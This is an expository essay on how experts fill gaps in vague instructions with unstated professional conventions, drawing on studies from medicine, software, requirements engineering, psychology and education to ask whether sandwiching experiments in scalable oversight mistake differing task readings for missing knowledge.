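# How experts fill gaps in vague task instructions with unstated conventions, and what this means for sandwiching experiments

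## Unstated conventions, vague instructions and sandwiching experiments

Instructions for skilled work are nearly always incomplete. A doctor who asks a colleague for a patient summary, or a programmer who asks for a new feature, says what they want but leaves out most of what would make it good. An instruction is *underspecified* when it leaves open something that affects the quality of the result. People trained in a field tend to fill these gaps with its *tacit conventions*, which are norms that practitioners apply without being told to, and often without noticing.

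Readers with different backgrounds may fill the same gap differently. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) gives the example of a requirement that a system provide "real-time" analytics on server performance. A system administrator may think of figures that refresh every minute, a software engineer of millisecond precision, and a business manager of an update once an hour or once a day. Each has a different *task reading*, which is what a person takes an instruction to ask for, including the criteria for success. Psychologists call this task construal. Even if all three are skilled, they would approve different systems because their criteria differ.

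*Missing knowledge* is the lack of a fact or skill needed to do or judge a task, even when the person knows the criteria. The distinction between missing knowledge and not knowing the conventions matters for *sandwiching* experiments, where non-experts supervise an AI model more capable than they are, and experts then judge how well the non-experts did. The *expert–novice gap* is the difference between experts' and non-experts' results or judgements on the same task. In the standard description of sandwiching, this gap comes from missing skill or knowledge, but some of it may come from unstated conventions that the experts follow and the non-experts don't know.

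### A summary, an effect and a patch

Emergency physicians open their notes with a one-liner, a single sentence that condenses a patient's age and sex, medical history and main complaint. A doctor in that setting who asks for "a summary of this patient" wants something close to it. The one-liner has a *genre norm*, a tacit convention about what a kind of document contains and how it is arranged. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) asked 21 emergency physicians to compare one-liners by doctors with one-liners by a language model. The physicians' written reasons give a fair picture of the norm. They wanted the part of the history that bears on today's complaint. One of them faulted a summary for omitting a heart-rhythm disorder that could have caused dizziness before the patient's fall. They also wanted correct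 dates for recent events, and details that would change what they did next, such as unstable vital signs. An outsider couldn't infer these preferences from the word "summary". The hospital notes behind each case averaged about 5,600 words, and even a conscientious outsider might well have condensed them evenly, from the first illness to the last.

Doctors hold each other to the norm even when they struggle to put it into words. A doctor in *The social construction of teacher and learner identities in medicine and surgery* complains about colleagues who begin with a bypass operation and a drug list instead of "He's got chest pain". But according to *What do we transfer in case discussions?*, doctors find it difficult to explain how a good presentation shows mastery, so students have to guess. In *Learning Oral Presentation Skills*, a study of how medical students learn to present patients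 aloud, Haber and Lingard (2001) found that some students told to "be brief" read faster instead of cutting anything.

A *disciplinary default* is the method or standard that a field uses when nobody names another. If an official asks for an estimate of a training scheme's effect on wages, an economist will ordinarily take "effect" to mean the causal effect, which is how much more the trainees earn than they would have earned without the scheme. Nobody can observe what they would have earned, so she looks for a comparison group, worries that people who enrol differ from people who do not, and reports how uncertain the estimate is. Somebody without her training may just subtract one average wage from another. She would not accept that as an answer, even if the subtraction were correct.

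The third case comes from software, where a *codebase convention* is a project's norm for how contributors write, test and document changes. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on Jinja, a Python library for filling templates with data. The task concerned `groupby`, a function that sorts items into groups, and the task description covered only how the function should behave when it runs. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs tests by itself, added an option to ignore the difference between upper and lower case, wrote new tests and updated the function's documentation. Its patch, or set of changes, passed all 171 functional checks.

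It was still incomplete. Jinja's maintainers require an entry in the project's changelog, `CHANGES.rst`, which lists what is new in each version, and the agent had not edited that file. The task description didn't mention a changelog. The rule is written in the project's contribution guide, where a newcomer who thought to look could have found it.

Other conventions of a codebase are not written down in this way. He and colleagues also describe a task on Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units that language models process. Its existing code catches an error caused by certain malformed characters, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. A second agent added a new way to encode text in chunks but left out the repair. This patch also passed all 18 of its functional checks. A contributor would have had to read the old code and infer that its developers wanted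 the same protection for any new route to the encoder.

### What the author requires and what she leaves open

In the Jinja task, the new behaviour of `groupby` was an explicit requirement because the description stated it. The changelog entry was an *implicit requirement*, meaning one that the instruction does not state but that its author expects the work to meet. Other choices were open, presumably including the names of the variables inside the function. The instruction mentions neither variable names nor the changelog, so a reader can't tell from its wording which of these is left to them.

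One rough test is whether the author would send the work back. For example, a maintainer returns a patch that lacks a changelog entry but merges one with variable names she would not have chosen. The line is not always sharp, because projects have recommendations as well as obligations, and He and colleagues count both among a repository's norms. The test also depends on someone who knows the convention, and an outsider working alone has no such person to ask.

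Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built part of this distinction into a system that asks non-expert users about a website they want. A user can answer each question by saying that she does not care, which leaves the choice to the model, or that she does not know, which means the question is beyond her understanding. But a user can sincerely not care about something a professional would insist on, because her answer reflects her own understanding of the task and she can be wrong about what a good website needs.

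### Why people do not notice that they have filled a gap

Researchers have worked on this for decades in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with finding out and writing down what a system must do. In *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) define *unconscious disambiguation* as the process by which a reader, unaware that a text has other meanings, takes the first one that comes to mind as the only one. They cite the consultant Don Gause's list of the five most important sources of requirements failure, which includes too much unconscious disambiguation.

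Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, repeat an example of a default that depends on the reader's discipline. A specification says that the pumps of a tank must shut off if the water level remains above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The level varies continually, so an engineer has to decide which summary of those four seconds to compare with 100: the mean, the median, the root mean square (the square root of the average squared level) or the minimum. The software engineers took the minimum without saying so. In many other branches of engineering, the standard reading would be the root mean square. Suppose waves move the level between 98 and 110 metres in a regular pattern around 104. The mean, the median and the root mean square are all about 104, so under any of those readings the pumps stop. The minimum is 98,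 so under the software engineers' reading even well-written code would keep the pumps running for as long as the waves last.

*Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) offers a model of when an analyst asks a customer for clarification. The analyst first interprets the customer's words, then checks that interpretation against what he already believes about the customer's goals, the other requirements, the field and the system he has begun to imagine. He asks only if something conflicts, so a wrong interpretation that fits his beliefs goes unquestioned. In one interview, a customer wanted an automatic baby swing with some novelty in its movement, and the analyst took her to mean changes of frequency. The mistake surfaced only when she later mentioned sequences of movement in different directions.

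A correct guess is even harder to notice, because nothing later contradicts it. Ferrari and colleagues suspect that this happens constantly, but they found no instance of it in their interviews and call it a theoretical phenomenon. Their evidence is also limited, since it comes from 34 staged interviews in which one of them always played the analyst, and from the 232 remarks that he perceived as ambiguous. They present the result as a vision, not a rigorous study. Still, if the model is roughly right, it explains why experts may leave conventions unstated. An expert's guesses about her own field nearly always fit, so she seldom gets any signal that she has guessed. When she writes an instruction herself, she has little reason to state a convention that she has never experienced as a choice.

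An outsider is no better at noticing these ambiguities. Kamsties and colleagues distinguish ambiguities that any attentive reader of the language can spot from those that only a reader who knows the context can. For one requirements document, they report 4 of the first kind and 54 of the second. One document proves little about proportions, but in principle an outsider can spot only the first kind. For example, someone who does not know that engineers summarise a varying level in several ways will find the sentence about the pumps clear. *TAPHSIR* (2022) uses the term *unacknowledged ambiguity* for cases where several people each regard a requirement as unambiguous but read it differently.

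Berry and colleagues observe that two people understand each other if both know the rules of grammar or both ignore them, but run into trouble if only one knows them. The same holds for conventions in general, so asking people whether an instruction was clear will not uncover the problem. Ribeiro (2016) similarly points out that the inspections and discussions software teams usually use to clear up ambiguity may miss the types that people resolve subconsciously. Kamsties and colleagues say the most effective method is to have several people write down their interpretations separately and then compare them, though they think this is practical only for small sets of requirements.

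### Sandwiching and its three roles

Developers train AI models partly on human judgements of the models' output, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. It is hard to study because testing a supervision method requires someone who knows the right answer. To get around this, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 that researchers choose tasks at which an existing model is better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. This approach is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

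*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design with three roles. The non-expert participants "understand the task and are well aligned" but lack some skill or knowledge they need to do the task or oversee the model reliably without assistance. The model has most or all of the necessary ability, but users cannot rely on it to apply that ability as they wish. The expert evaluators have everything they need to oversee the task and make an honest effort to do so.

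The non-experts work with the model, using the oversight method under test, until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts take part only after that, and their verdict is the *reference judgement*, the standard against which the experimenters score both the non-experts and the model. If a task has an answer key, the key can replace the experts' verdict, as it did in Bowman and colleagues' own first trial, which used multiple-choice questions. They illustrate the full design with the question, taken from Cotra, of whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice.

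The non-experts may not use any help from the experts until the final evaluation, including anything the experts have already written. This rule is useful because it imitates a future in which no human expert can check the model, but it also keeps participants from using the sources that record a field's conventions. If Jinja's maintainers were the experts in such an experiment and the rule were applied strictly, participants couldn't read the maintainers' contribution guide, even though the maintainers would then judge the patch by the rules in it.

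Zhou and colleagues give the non-expert a somewhat different role, in which she has the intention and the expert judges how closely the result matches it. They say she faces a *specification gap* when she gives incomplete instructions and a *verification gap* when she cannot check the result. But in most of their tests, a language model played the user, and they gave it the full list of requirements later used in the evaluation. Such a simulated user can express a requirement badly or fail to follow a technical question, but it has been told about every requirement on the list.

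### Could she not tell, or did she not know?

Suppose a non-expert reviews the Jinja patch in a sandwiching experiment. She tries the new option, sees that all 171 checks pass, reads the documentation and approves the patch. A maintainer then rejects it because it has no changelog entry, and the experimenters record one error.

She may have known that the maintainers wanted a changelog entry but been unable to tell that it was missing. The agent had added a note to the function's documentation to mark what had changed in the new version, and someone with missing knowledge of Python projects could easily mistake that note for the changelog. Or she may have had no idea that the maintainers wanted an entry. In that case, she took the task to be making the function behave as described, and her verdict was correct by that standard, though the score is the same under either explanation.

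The two cases need different remedies. In the first, an assistant that accurately answered her questions about the patch would help, because she would think to ask where the changelog entry was. In the second, she has no reason to ask, and she might keep approving such patches with growing confidence until someone told her the rule. One sentence stating the rule in the instructions would be enough to fix this, but it wouldn't help in the first case, where she already knows the rule.

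Most of what follows depends on which of these errors sandwiching experiments record. One view is that non-experts understand the task as well as experts do and lack only knowledge. A second is that part of the gap comes from non-experts reading the task differently, which experimenters have been counting as a lack of ability. A third is that ability can't be separated from understanding the task, because learning what a task requires is part of learning to do it. For example, a maintainer knows that a changelog entry belongs in the patch because she knows what people who upgrade the library use it for.

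## The view that non-experts lack knowledge or skill

Translation is one of the examples in Cotra's 2021 proposal. Developers first train a model to translate between English and French, using examples and feedback from people fluent in both. People who speak only one of the languages, and have at most a dictionary for the other, then try to get equally good translations from the model. An English speaker knows what a translation is and, like the bilingual judges, wants a French sentence that means the same as the English one. But she can't check the model's French sentence because she doesn't know French.

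According to the first view of the expert–novice gap, everyone agrees on what a good result would be in most sandwiching tasks, and experts can recognise one because they know more. The experts' verdict is then easy to interpret, because non-experts would have reached it too if they had the same knowledge. If non-experts reach that verdict by working with an unreliable model, the oversight method has probably extracted the missing knowledge from the model.

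### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a first, deliberately simple test of the idea with ten people hired through a data-labelling company. Five answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. The other five answered multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long. Reading one of these stories usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model in any way they liked, then another 100 alone.

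In one MMLU question, a company buys farmland under a deed restricting later lots to at least two acres and to single-family homes. The task is to classify the restriction as an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. One participant asked the model to define the terms one at a time, restarted the conversation, asked it the whole question and correctly chose "negative covenant". This participant lacked some definitions, which the model supplied, but did not have to work out what would count as a good answer.

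The missing knowledge is even easier to identify in the QuALITY task. The time limit kept participants from reading the full story, and any of them could presumably have answered most of the questions if they had read it.

| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model, average | 75% | 77% |
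| Participants' combined vote, alone | 66% | 50% |
| Participants' combined vote, with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

On average, participants with the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points on both tasks. The largest gain over unaided work was 36 points, on QuALITY, when participants' answers were combined in a vote that gave more weight to confident answers. The average individual gained 28 points on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU. The model dates from 2022, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest. The expert figures are also less reliable than they seem. The 90% for MMLU is a guess by its creators, because nobody had measured experts on it, and the QuALITY "experts" were a team of readers with no time limit.

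The averages leave out one participant per task. On MMLU, one person scored 84% alone, compared with 57% for the other four, and on QuALITY one scored 89%, compared with 49% for the others. Both unaided scores were higher than the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues excluded these two participants because a sandwiching experiment needs people who lack something the model can provide, and these two seemed unusually good at trivia and at speed-reading. They acknowledge that excluding them creates a selection effect.

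The exclusions also show that they could check part of their definition of a non-expert, since an unaided score indicates, at least roughly, whether someone lacks knowledge or skill that the task needs. The experiment had no comparable measure of whether participants understood the task, though questions like the one about the deed hardly needed one.

Some indirect evidence suggests that participants did understand the questions. They saw the correct answer after each one. Learning a fact about deeds would not help with a later question about sociology, but a mistaken idea of what the questions required would have recurred, and the feedback would have exposed it. If such mistakes had been common, accuracy should have climbed as people worked through the set. It rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Four people per task is a very small sample,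 but we would expect this result if participants read the questions correctly from the start.

### Web access, time and money

If non-experts lack only facts, they might catch up once they can look things up. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *GPQA* with 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. The writers revised their questions after another specialist in the field had tried them and commented, which should have removed much of the ambiguity. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but they got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

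These non-experts were highly educated and used to exams, so they are very unlikely to have misunderstood what they had to do in a multiple-choice chemistry question. They had access to a great deal of writing by chemists, but half an hour was not enough time to work out an answer from it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied non-experts who had a model's answers to work from. They used two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, because ordinary participants were unlikely to know anything about these subjects that the model did not. In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, and the model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants got 55% right before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, compared with the 75% they would have got by copying its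 answers.

Recchia and colleagues went back to Bowman and colleagues' 2022 data to find out why the participants had beaten the model. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This could happen if participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the model said. Harder questions might also have led to longer conversations, so the correlation doesn't prove that people worked this way. But if they did, the gain came from combining their own knowledge with the model's answers, and it would shrink on questions about which they knew nothing, which is consistent with the later result.

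A minority of participants did catch the model's mistakes. In 72 cases in the first study, a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together an answer from what it told them, or both. Half of the participants had also seen the model argue for each of the two options before the conversation. This didn't change their overall accuracy, but they did better on questions the model got wrong.

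The second study gave people many more resources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The participants saw the model's answer to each question, which was again right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check that the model had written. The group with the list got 73% right, and the group without it got 74%. The last 39 participants could earn another $15 for each correct answer, but they also did no better than the model.

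On average, participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Ten other people did the research without seeing any answer from the model, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study. A group of ten is too small to show much about the value of working without the model's answer. However, the two high scores suggest that the information was available and that most people lacked the skill to find or weigh it, so the first view has to include skill as well as facts.

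Simpler explanations may not be enough to close the gap either. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, gave 13 users of a commercial data platform timed certification questions and an AI assistant. With the ordinary assistant, novices correctly answered 49% of the questions on which they used it, and experts 68%. With a version that gave novices plainer language and step-by-step directions, and experts shorter, more technical answers, the figures were 56% and 74%. The gap stayed about the same, but this is weak evidence because the study had only five novices and four experts.

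### The circular model

All of these studies used questions with a fixed answer. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed people on a task closer to a real job. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to work with a coding agent on an assignment that a company had used to assess applicants for data-science jobs. The assignment was to produce a notebook, a document that combines code with results and commentary, containing a model that predicts which employees will leave. The researchers classified 8 participants as experts and 12 as novices, using participants' ratings of their own data-science experience and skill.

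The dataset had no record of who had left, as the brief stated, so participants had to construct a substitute. When the researchers simply gave the agent the brief, it built the substitute from the same variables it then used for prediction. Suppose the agent labels everyone who attends few meetings as a leaver, then trains a model to predict leaving from the number of meetings. The model will appear extremely accurate because it reproduces the agent's rule, but it will have learned nothing about who actually leaves.

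Two experts noticed that their model was circular in this way, but no novice did. When the researchers asked which variables their model used, 4 of 7 experts could explain them, but only 1 of 10 novices could. Yet the novices' notebooks were more complete than the experts'. Two designers produced everything the brief asked for but answered none of the questions about their own work correctly.

This is probably the best evidence for the first view from open-ended work. A circular model is useless to anyone who wants to know which employees will leave, so a designer who understood the problem would reject it as firmly as a data scientist would. Another designer knew she was supposed to look for mistakes in the agent's output but didn't know enough to find them, and said that she "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading".

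But expertise was far from sufficient. Of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 were circular, including four by experts. One expert handed the work to several agents and ran out of time to review the result. Participants also reviewed, without AI, another notebook in which the researchers had planted errors. None of the 20 participants pointed out that its figures showed correlations of almost exactly zero while its text explained what a negative correlation would mean.

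Novices' uncertainty about the missing record of who had left is much weaker evidence for the view. Afterwards, 5 of 12 novices and 3 of 8 experts could not say whether the dataset contained that record. Since the brief stated outright that it did not, people in both groups had most likely skimmed the brief or forgotten it. Ma and colleagues describe all their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

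### What an answer key settles

A multiple-choice question settles most of what an instruction usually leaves open. The options fix the form and length of the answer, and the participant knows that one of them is right and that her score depends on choosing it. If she misunderstands the question, she may notice and correct her mistake because none of the options will fit her reading.

Some room for interpretation remains. In one of Recchia and colleagues' questions, participants choose the better translation into standard Lojban of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", where "cry" can mean weep or shout. But the two options differ only in the verb, so participants can see exactly which choice they have to make. If they had to translate the sentence from scratch, they would have to notice the ambiguity themselves.

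When non-experts fall short on questions like these, a lack of knowledge or skill is nearly the only explanation left. The studies are therefore good evidence that this lack is real and often large, even among people who have the web, a capable model and a financial reason to try. They can't show how much different readings of a task contribute to the gap in other settings, because the answer key holds everyone to the same reading.

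Bowman and colleagues list the use of "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among the limitations of their experiment, and call the setting relatively unrealistic. Cotra, by contrast, wanted researchers to work on fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice or summarising, for which nobody can write down a formula that separates good results from bad ones. Experts are most likely to apply standards that the instructions don't mention when they work on tasks like these.

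### What the ban on expert help withholds

The full sandwiching design makes this harder to detect, because the ban on expert-written material withholds both facts and conventions. In the medical example, it rules out the medical literature, which contains facts about diseases and drugs as well as professional standards, such as which warnings to include and when to tell someone to see a doctor in person. If the clinicians then judge the advice inappropriate, the score doesn't show whether facts or conventions were missing.

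A defender of the first view could reply that the ban is meant to be severe because it simulates a future without experts to consult. This is a good reason to withhold facts, since a sufficiently advanced system may rely on facts that no human has discovered, but it is a weaker reason to withhold conventions. Doctors' standards for giving advice will still exist when models know more medicine than doctors do, and whoever supervises the models could read those standards. The ban may therefore make experiments on established kinds of work harder than the situation they are meant to imitate, though it may be realistic for new kinds of work, which may not have conventions yet.

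Relaxing the ban in a test with an answer key would not show how much the ban matters, because a style guide is of little use to someone who only has to choose between A and B. In *GPQA* and in Recchia and colleagues' second study, for example, non-experts could read whatever experts had put online and still did poorly.

Ma and colleagues deliberately chose an underspecified request, so their assignment could be read in different ways. One of the two designers with a complete notebook gave the agent only two instructions. He pasted in the brief and asked for a plan, and later he asked whether the prototype included everything on the list of required outputs. By that list, he had succeeded. He may have thought the task required more, because he also remarked that completing it well was "a different question entirely". The study can't show whether he would have looked for a circular model if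 someone had told him that this was what the assessors cared about, or whether he would have recognised one.

People in different jobs also seemed to look for different things. When the participants worked without AI on a flawed plan and a flawed notebook, the designers questioned the purpose of the analysis and paid attention to the visuals. The product managers asked about the deliverable and its audience, while the data scientists and software engineers looked at the method first. They may have looked for the faults they knew how to find, but they may also have had different ideas of what the work was for.

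## The view that non-experts read the task differently

The second view is that part of the gap between experts and non-experts arises because non-experts aim at a different result. A designer might do a good job of checking that a notebook is clear and complete, but still get a low mark from a data scientist who cared whether the method was sound. We would learn little from the mark about how well she could have done if she had known what the data scientist wanted.

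Much of the evidence for this view is older than language models. It comes from research on conversation and in schools, and from a long argument among psychologists about whether people reason badly or misunderstand the questions.

### What speakers leave out

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners understand more than a speaker says. A driver says she is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. She infers that he thinks it is open, though he hasn't said so, because otherwise his answer would be pointless. Grice argued that people can draw such inferences because they expect each other to cooperate. He spelled out this expectation in a set of maxims. One of them, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about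 reference*, stress that in Grice's account speakers do this for the sake of the people they address.

By this standard, an underspecified instruction can be good, because how much a writer needs to say depends on what the reader already knows. A maintainer doesn't need to remind a long-standing contributor to update the changelog, but an instruction without that reminder gives a newcomer too little information.

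The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues studied this dependence for decades. They use the term *common ground* for what people share and assume they share. Some of it comes from shared experience, such as an earlier conversation, and some from belonging to the same community, such as a profession or a city. In Clark and Murphy's *Audience design in meaning and reference* (1982), a speaker points at an empty chair and says "That woman is named Veronica". Anyone who saw the woman sitting there a moment ago will understand, and the speaker doesn't expect anyone else to.

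In conversation, people build common ground as they go. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of Alan, who says "my dogs" to mean his feet. He and Barbara have to reach a shared belief about what he means, and he relies on her to show whether she has understood. Once two people have settled on a way of referring to something, they can be very brief. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair took 54 words and six turns to identify a figure the first time, but only four words and two turns by the sixth time.

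In *References in Conversations Between Experts and Novices* (Isaacs and Clark, 1987), participants worked in pairs, with one telling the other how to arrange pictures of New York landmarks. Some participants knew the city well and others did not, and partners quickly worked out how much the other knew. New Yorkers used the names of buildings with each other but described the buildings' appearance when talking to novices, who picked up some of the names.

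Experts in such experiments rely on evidence from their partners. *What's in a Name?* reports a later study in which experts were better at judging which names a partner knew if they had worked with that partner before. The experts also learned about the partner's knowledge from the words the partner used, although partners sometimes described a thing even when they knew its name. The study had only two experts, so we can't conclude much from it about experts in general.

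A participant in a sandwiching experiment gets none of this help, because the experts don't take part until she has finished. If the author wrote the instruction for others in the field, nobody is there to notice that she is an outsider and explain further.

The New York experiment is still a favourable case, because a novice who hears the name of an unfamiliar building knows she is missing something and can ask. Nothing alerts a novice to an unstated criterion of success, which is why the rule about the water tank seemed clear to the software engineers.

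### Precedents from schools

The best-known demonstration that a score can depend on how the test-taker reads the task involves young children. In Jean Piaget's conservation task, an adult lays out two matching rows of counters, and the child agrees that they have the same number. The adult then spreads out one row and asks again. Young children often say that the longer row now has more, and Piaget concluded that they did not yet understand that rearranging things doesn't change their number.

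McGarrigle and Donaldson (1974), in *Conservation Accidents*, suspected that the adult's behaviour misled the children. An adult who deliberately moves the counters and then repeats a question seems to be asking about the effect of the move. Grice's account of conversation makes this a sensible inference, since there is little point in asking again if nothing relevant has changed. They therefore gave 80 children, aged about four to six, a version in which a "naughty" teddy bear escaped from its box and disturbed the row, apparently by accident. Many more children answered correctly, although the question was the same and the counters ended up in much the same position.

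Moore and Frye (1986) cast doubt on the conclusion that these children understood number all along and had only misread the adult. When the number of objects really did change, the accident made children less accurate. Some of them may have been so distracted by the bear that they paid little attention to the row and repeated their earlier answer. Success on a new version of a task is therefore good evidence that people misread the original only if people who lack the knowledge still fail the new version.

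Cooper and Dunne (2000), in *Assessing Children's Mathematical Knowledge*, studied older pupils taking national mathematics tests in England. Many of the questions were "realistic", meaning that they set a calculation in an everyday situation. One asks how many times a lift that carries up to 14 people must go up to take 269 people in the morning rush. Dividing 269 by 14 gives about 19.2, and the examiners wanted 20, because a lift cannot make a fifth of a trip. But they did not want pupils to consider that some people would take the stairs, or that the lift might leave half full. Pupils have to know how much realism to apply without being told in the question.

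In another question, about a mixed tennis competition, pupils were given the names of three boys and three girls and had to find all the possible pairs of one boy and one girl. There are nine, but some pupils wrote down three and stopped, as if they were drawing up the actual matches, in which each child would have one partner. Working-class pupils were more likely to do this than pupils from professional families. When an interviewer invited them to think again, some produced the remaining pairs. Those pupils could do the mathematics but would have got no credit on the written test. Cooper and Dunne found a wider gap between the social classes on realistic questions than on purely mathematical ones.

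The second chance in the interview gave a slight hint, because a child who hears an adult ask whether she has finished can guess that she hasn't. But the hint contained no mathematics, and a child who did not know how to list combinations systematically would have found it hard to get from three pairs to nine with so little help. This makes the tennis question a stronger precedent than the teddy bear.

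University students also interpret the same assignment in different ways. In *Reading-to-Write* (1990), Linda Flower and her colleagues asked first-year students to write something based on short texts about time management. Some students summarised the sources. Others summarised and added comments, used the topic as a starting point for their own opinions, or organised everything around an idea that connected the texts. Flower called a student's interpretation of the assignment a *task representation*, and found that students often did not realise they had a choice. We can't tell from the essays alone why a particular student wrote a summary. She may have thought the teacher wanted one, or she may not have known how to do anything more ambitious.

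### An excuse for any mistake

This kind of explanation could excuse almost any mistake, because with enough ingenuity one can find a reading under which the answer is correct. Psychologists who study reasoning have argued about this for years, often over a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. It describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Readers have to say which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

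Defenders of the majority say people are answering a different question. Some say readers take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, since the contrast with the other option would otherwise be odd. Others say readers take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, asked people to paraphrase the word as the problem used it, and most of the paraphrases were unrelated to mathematical probability.

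In *Individual Differences in Reasoning*, Stanovich and West (2000) tested such defences by comparing people's answers with their scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test. If the supposed mistake is just a different and equally sensible reading, the most able people have no obvious reason to avoid it. On the Linda problem, people who gave the standard answer tended to have higher SAT scores. Stanovich and West found no such advantage on some other problems, including certain questions about using background statistics, and thought the experimenters' own standard was more likely to be open to question there.

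In related work, they showed people an argument for the standard answer and an argument against it, then let them answer again. The idea is that people who understand a good standard better will tend to accept it. If participants switch to the standard answer after seeing both arguments, it is harder to argue that they had been following a different reading that they found more sensible. On several problems, more people moved towards the standard answer than away from it.

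These tests are useful but not conclusive. Working out what an examiner wants helps on the SAT, so high scorers may simply be better at guessing the intended reading. If so, the second view would predict their success on the Linda problem. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also found that most of the errors went away when they asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. They took this as support for the misreading account because the new question didn't use the word "probable". But counting may also make the logic easier to see, which is a problem like the one Moore and Frye found with the teddy bear.

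The comparison by ability is even less helpful for sandwiching. Experts will do better than non-experts by the experts' own standard whether their advantage consists of facts or of conventions, so their better performance can't distinguish between the two. Showing people both readings is more promising, and a later section describes experiments that do so. Until someone has run them, a claim that non-experts read a task differently needs support beyond their wrong answers, such as criteria they stated before seeing any output, or a pattern of errors that fits one particular reading, like the three tennis pairs.

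### What people want from the same answer

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria of this kind from experts and lay users. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The ten lay users had all received help from a dietitian or nutrition service, or from a tutor or teaching assistant. Each person read three requests to a language model in the relevant field and wrote rules for judging a good answer, then read three models' answers and revised the rules. Five language models did the same exercise, using answers and criteria generated in August 2024.

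In one request, a person trying to cut down on added sugar asks whether a cinnamon breakfast cereal is a good choice. One dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and protein. A lay user wanted it to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. Missing knowledge explains at least part of this difference, because someone who has never learned the thresholds can't require an answer to apply them.

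Other differences are harder to explain this way. Before seeing any output, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria that called for follow-up questions, while the lay users wrote none. The dietitians wanted to know about the person's eating history, preferences and state of mind, since correct advice can fail if it ignores them. The lay users could have written "ask me what I like to eat" without any training in nutrition. The dietitians seem to have read the task as the start of a consultation, while the lay users seem to have read it as a request for information.

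A request for help with an algebra problem shows something similar. The student has completed one step and asks for hints on how to continue, but not the answer. After reading the models' attempts, one teacher wrote that the response should stop at step 1, because the student doesn't need the other steps until that one is done. One lay user wanted the response to walk the student through the whole procedure and point out where they were. Both could presumably solve the equation, but they had different ideas of what a hint is for. The lay users did not all agree, though, and another wrote that the response should leave the student to finish the problem.

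The lists also need careful interpretation because people leave things out when they write criteria, just as they do when they write instructions. Before seeing any answers, the experts in both fields wrote no criteria about visual formatting, while the lay users wrote an average of 1.8 in nutrition and 1.0 in mathematics. After reading the answers, the dietitians added an average of 1.4 formatting criteria and the teachers 1.8. The dietitians also went from no criteria about whether the answer was understandable to an average of 4.2, more than the lay users wrote at either stage. They surely wanted understandable answers from the start, but they wrote this down only after reading a badly written one. Similarly, a lay user who did not ask for follow-up questions might have been pleased to see them.

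The language models mostly turned the request into criteria. For a woman with Crohn's disease, for example, one model required "clear, actionable dietary advice" tailored to her age, sex and condition. A non-expert who asked one of these models for a checklist would have learned little about what a dietitian looks for. Szymanski and colleagues gave the models very plain prompts, and newer models may well do better.

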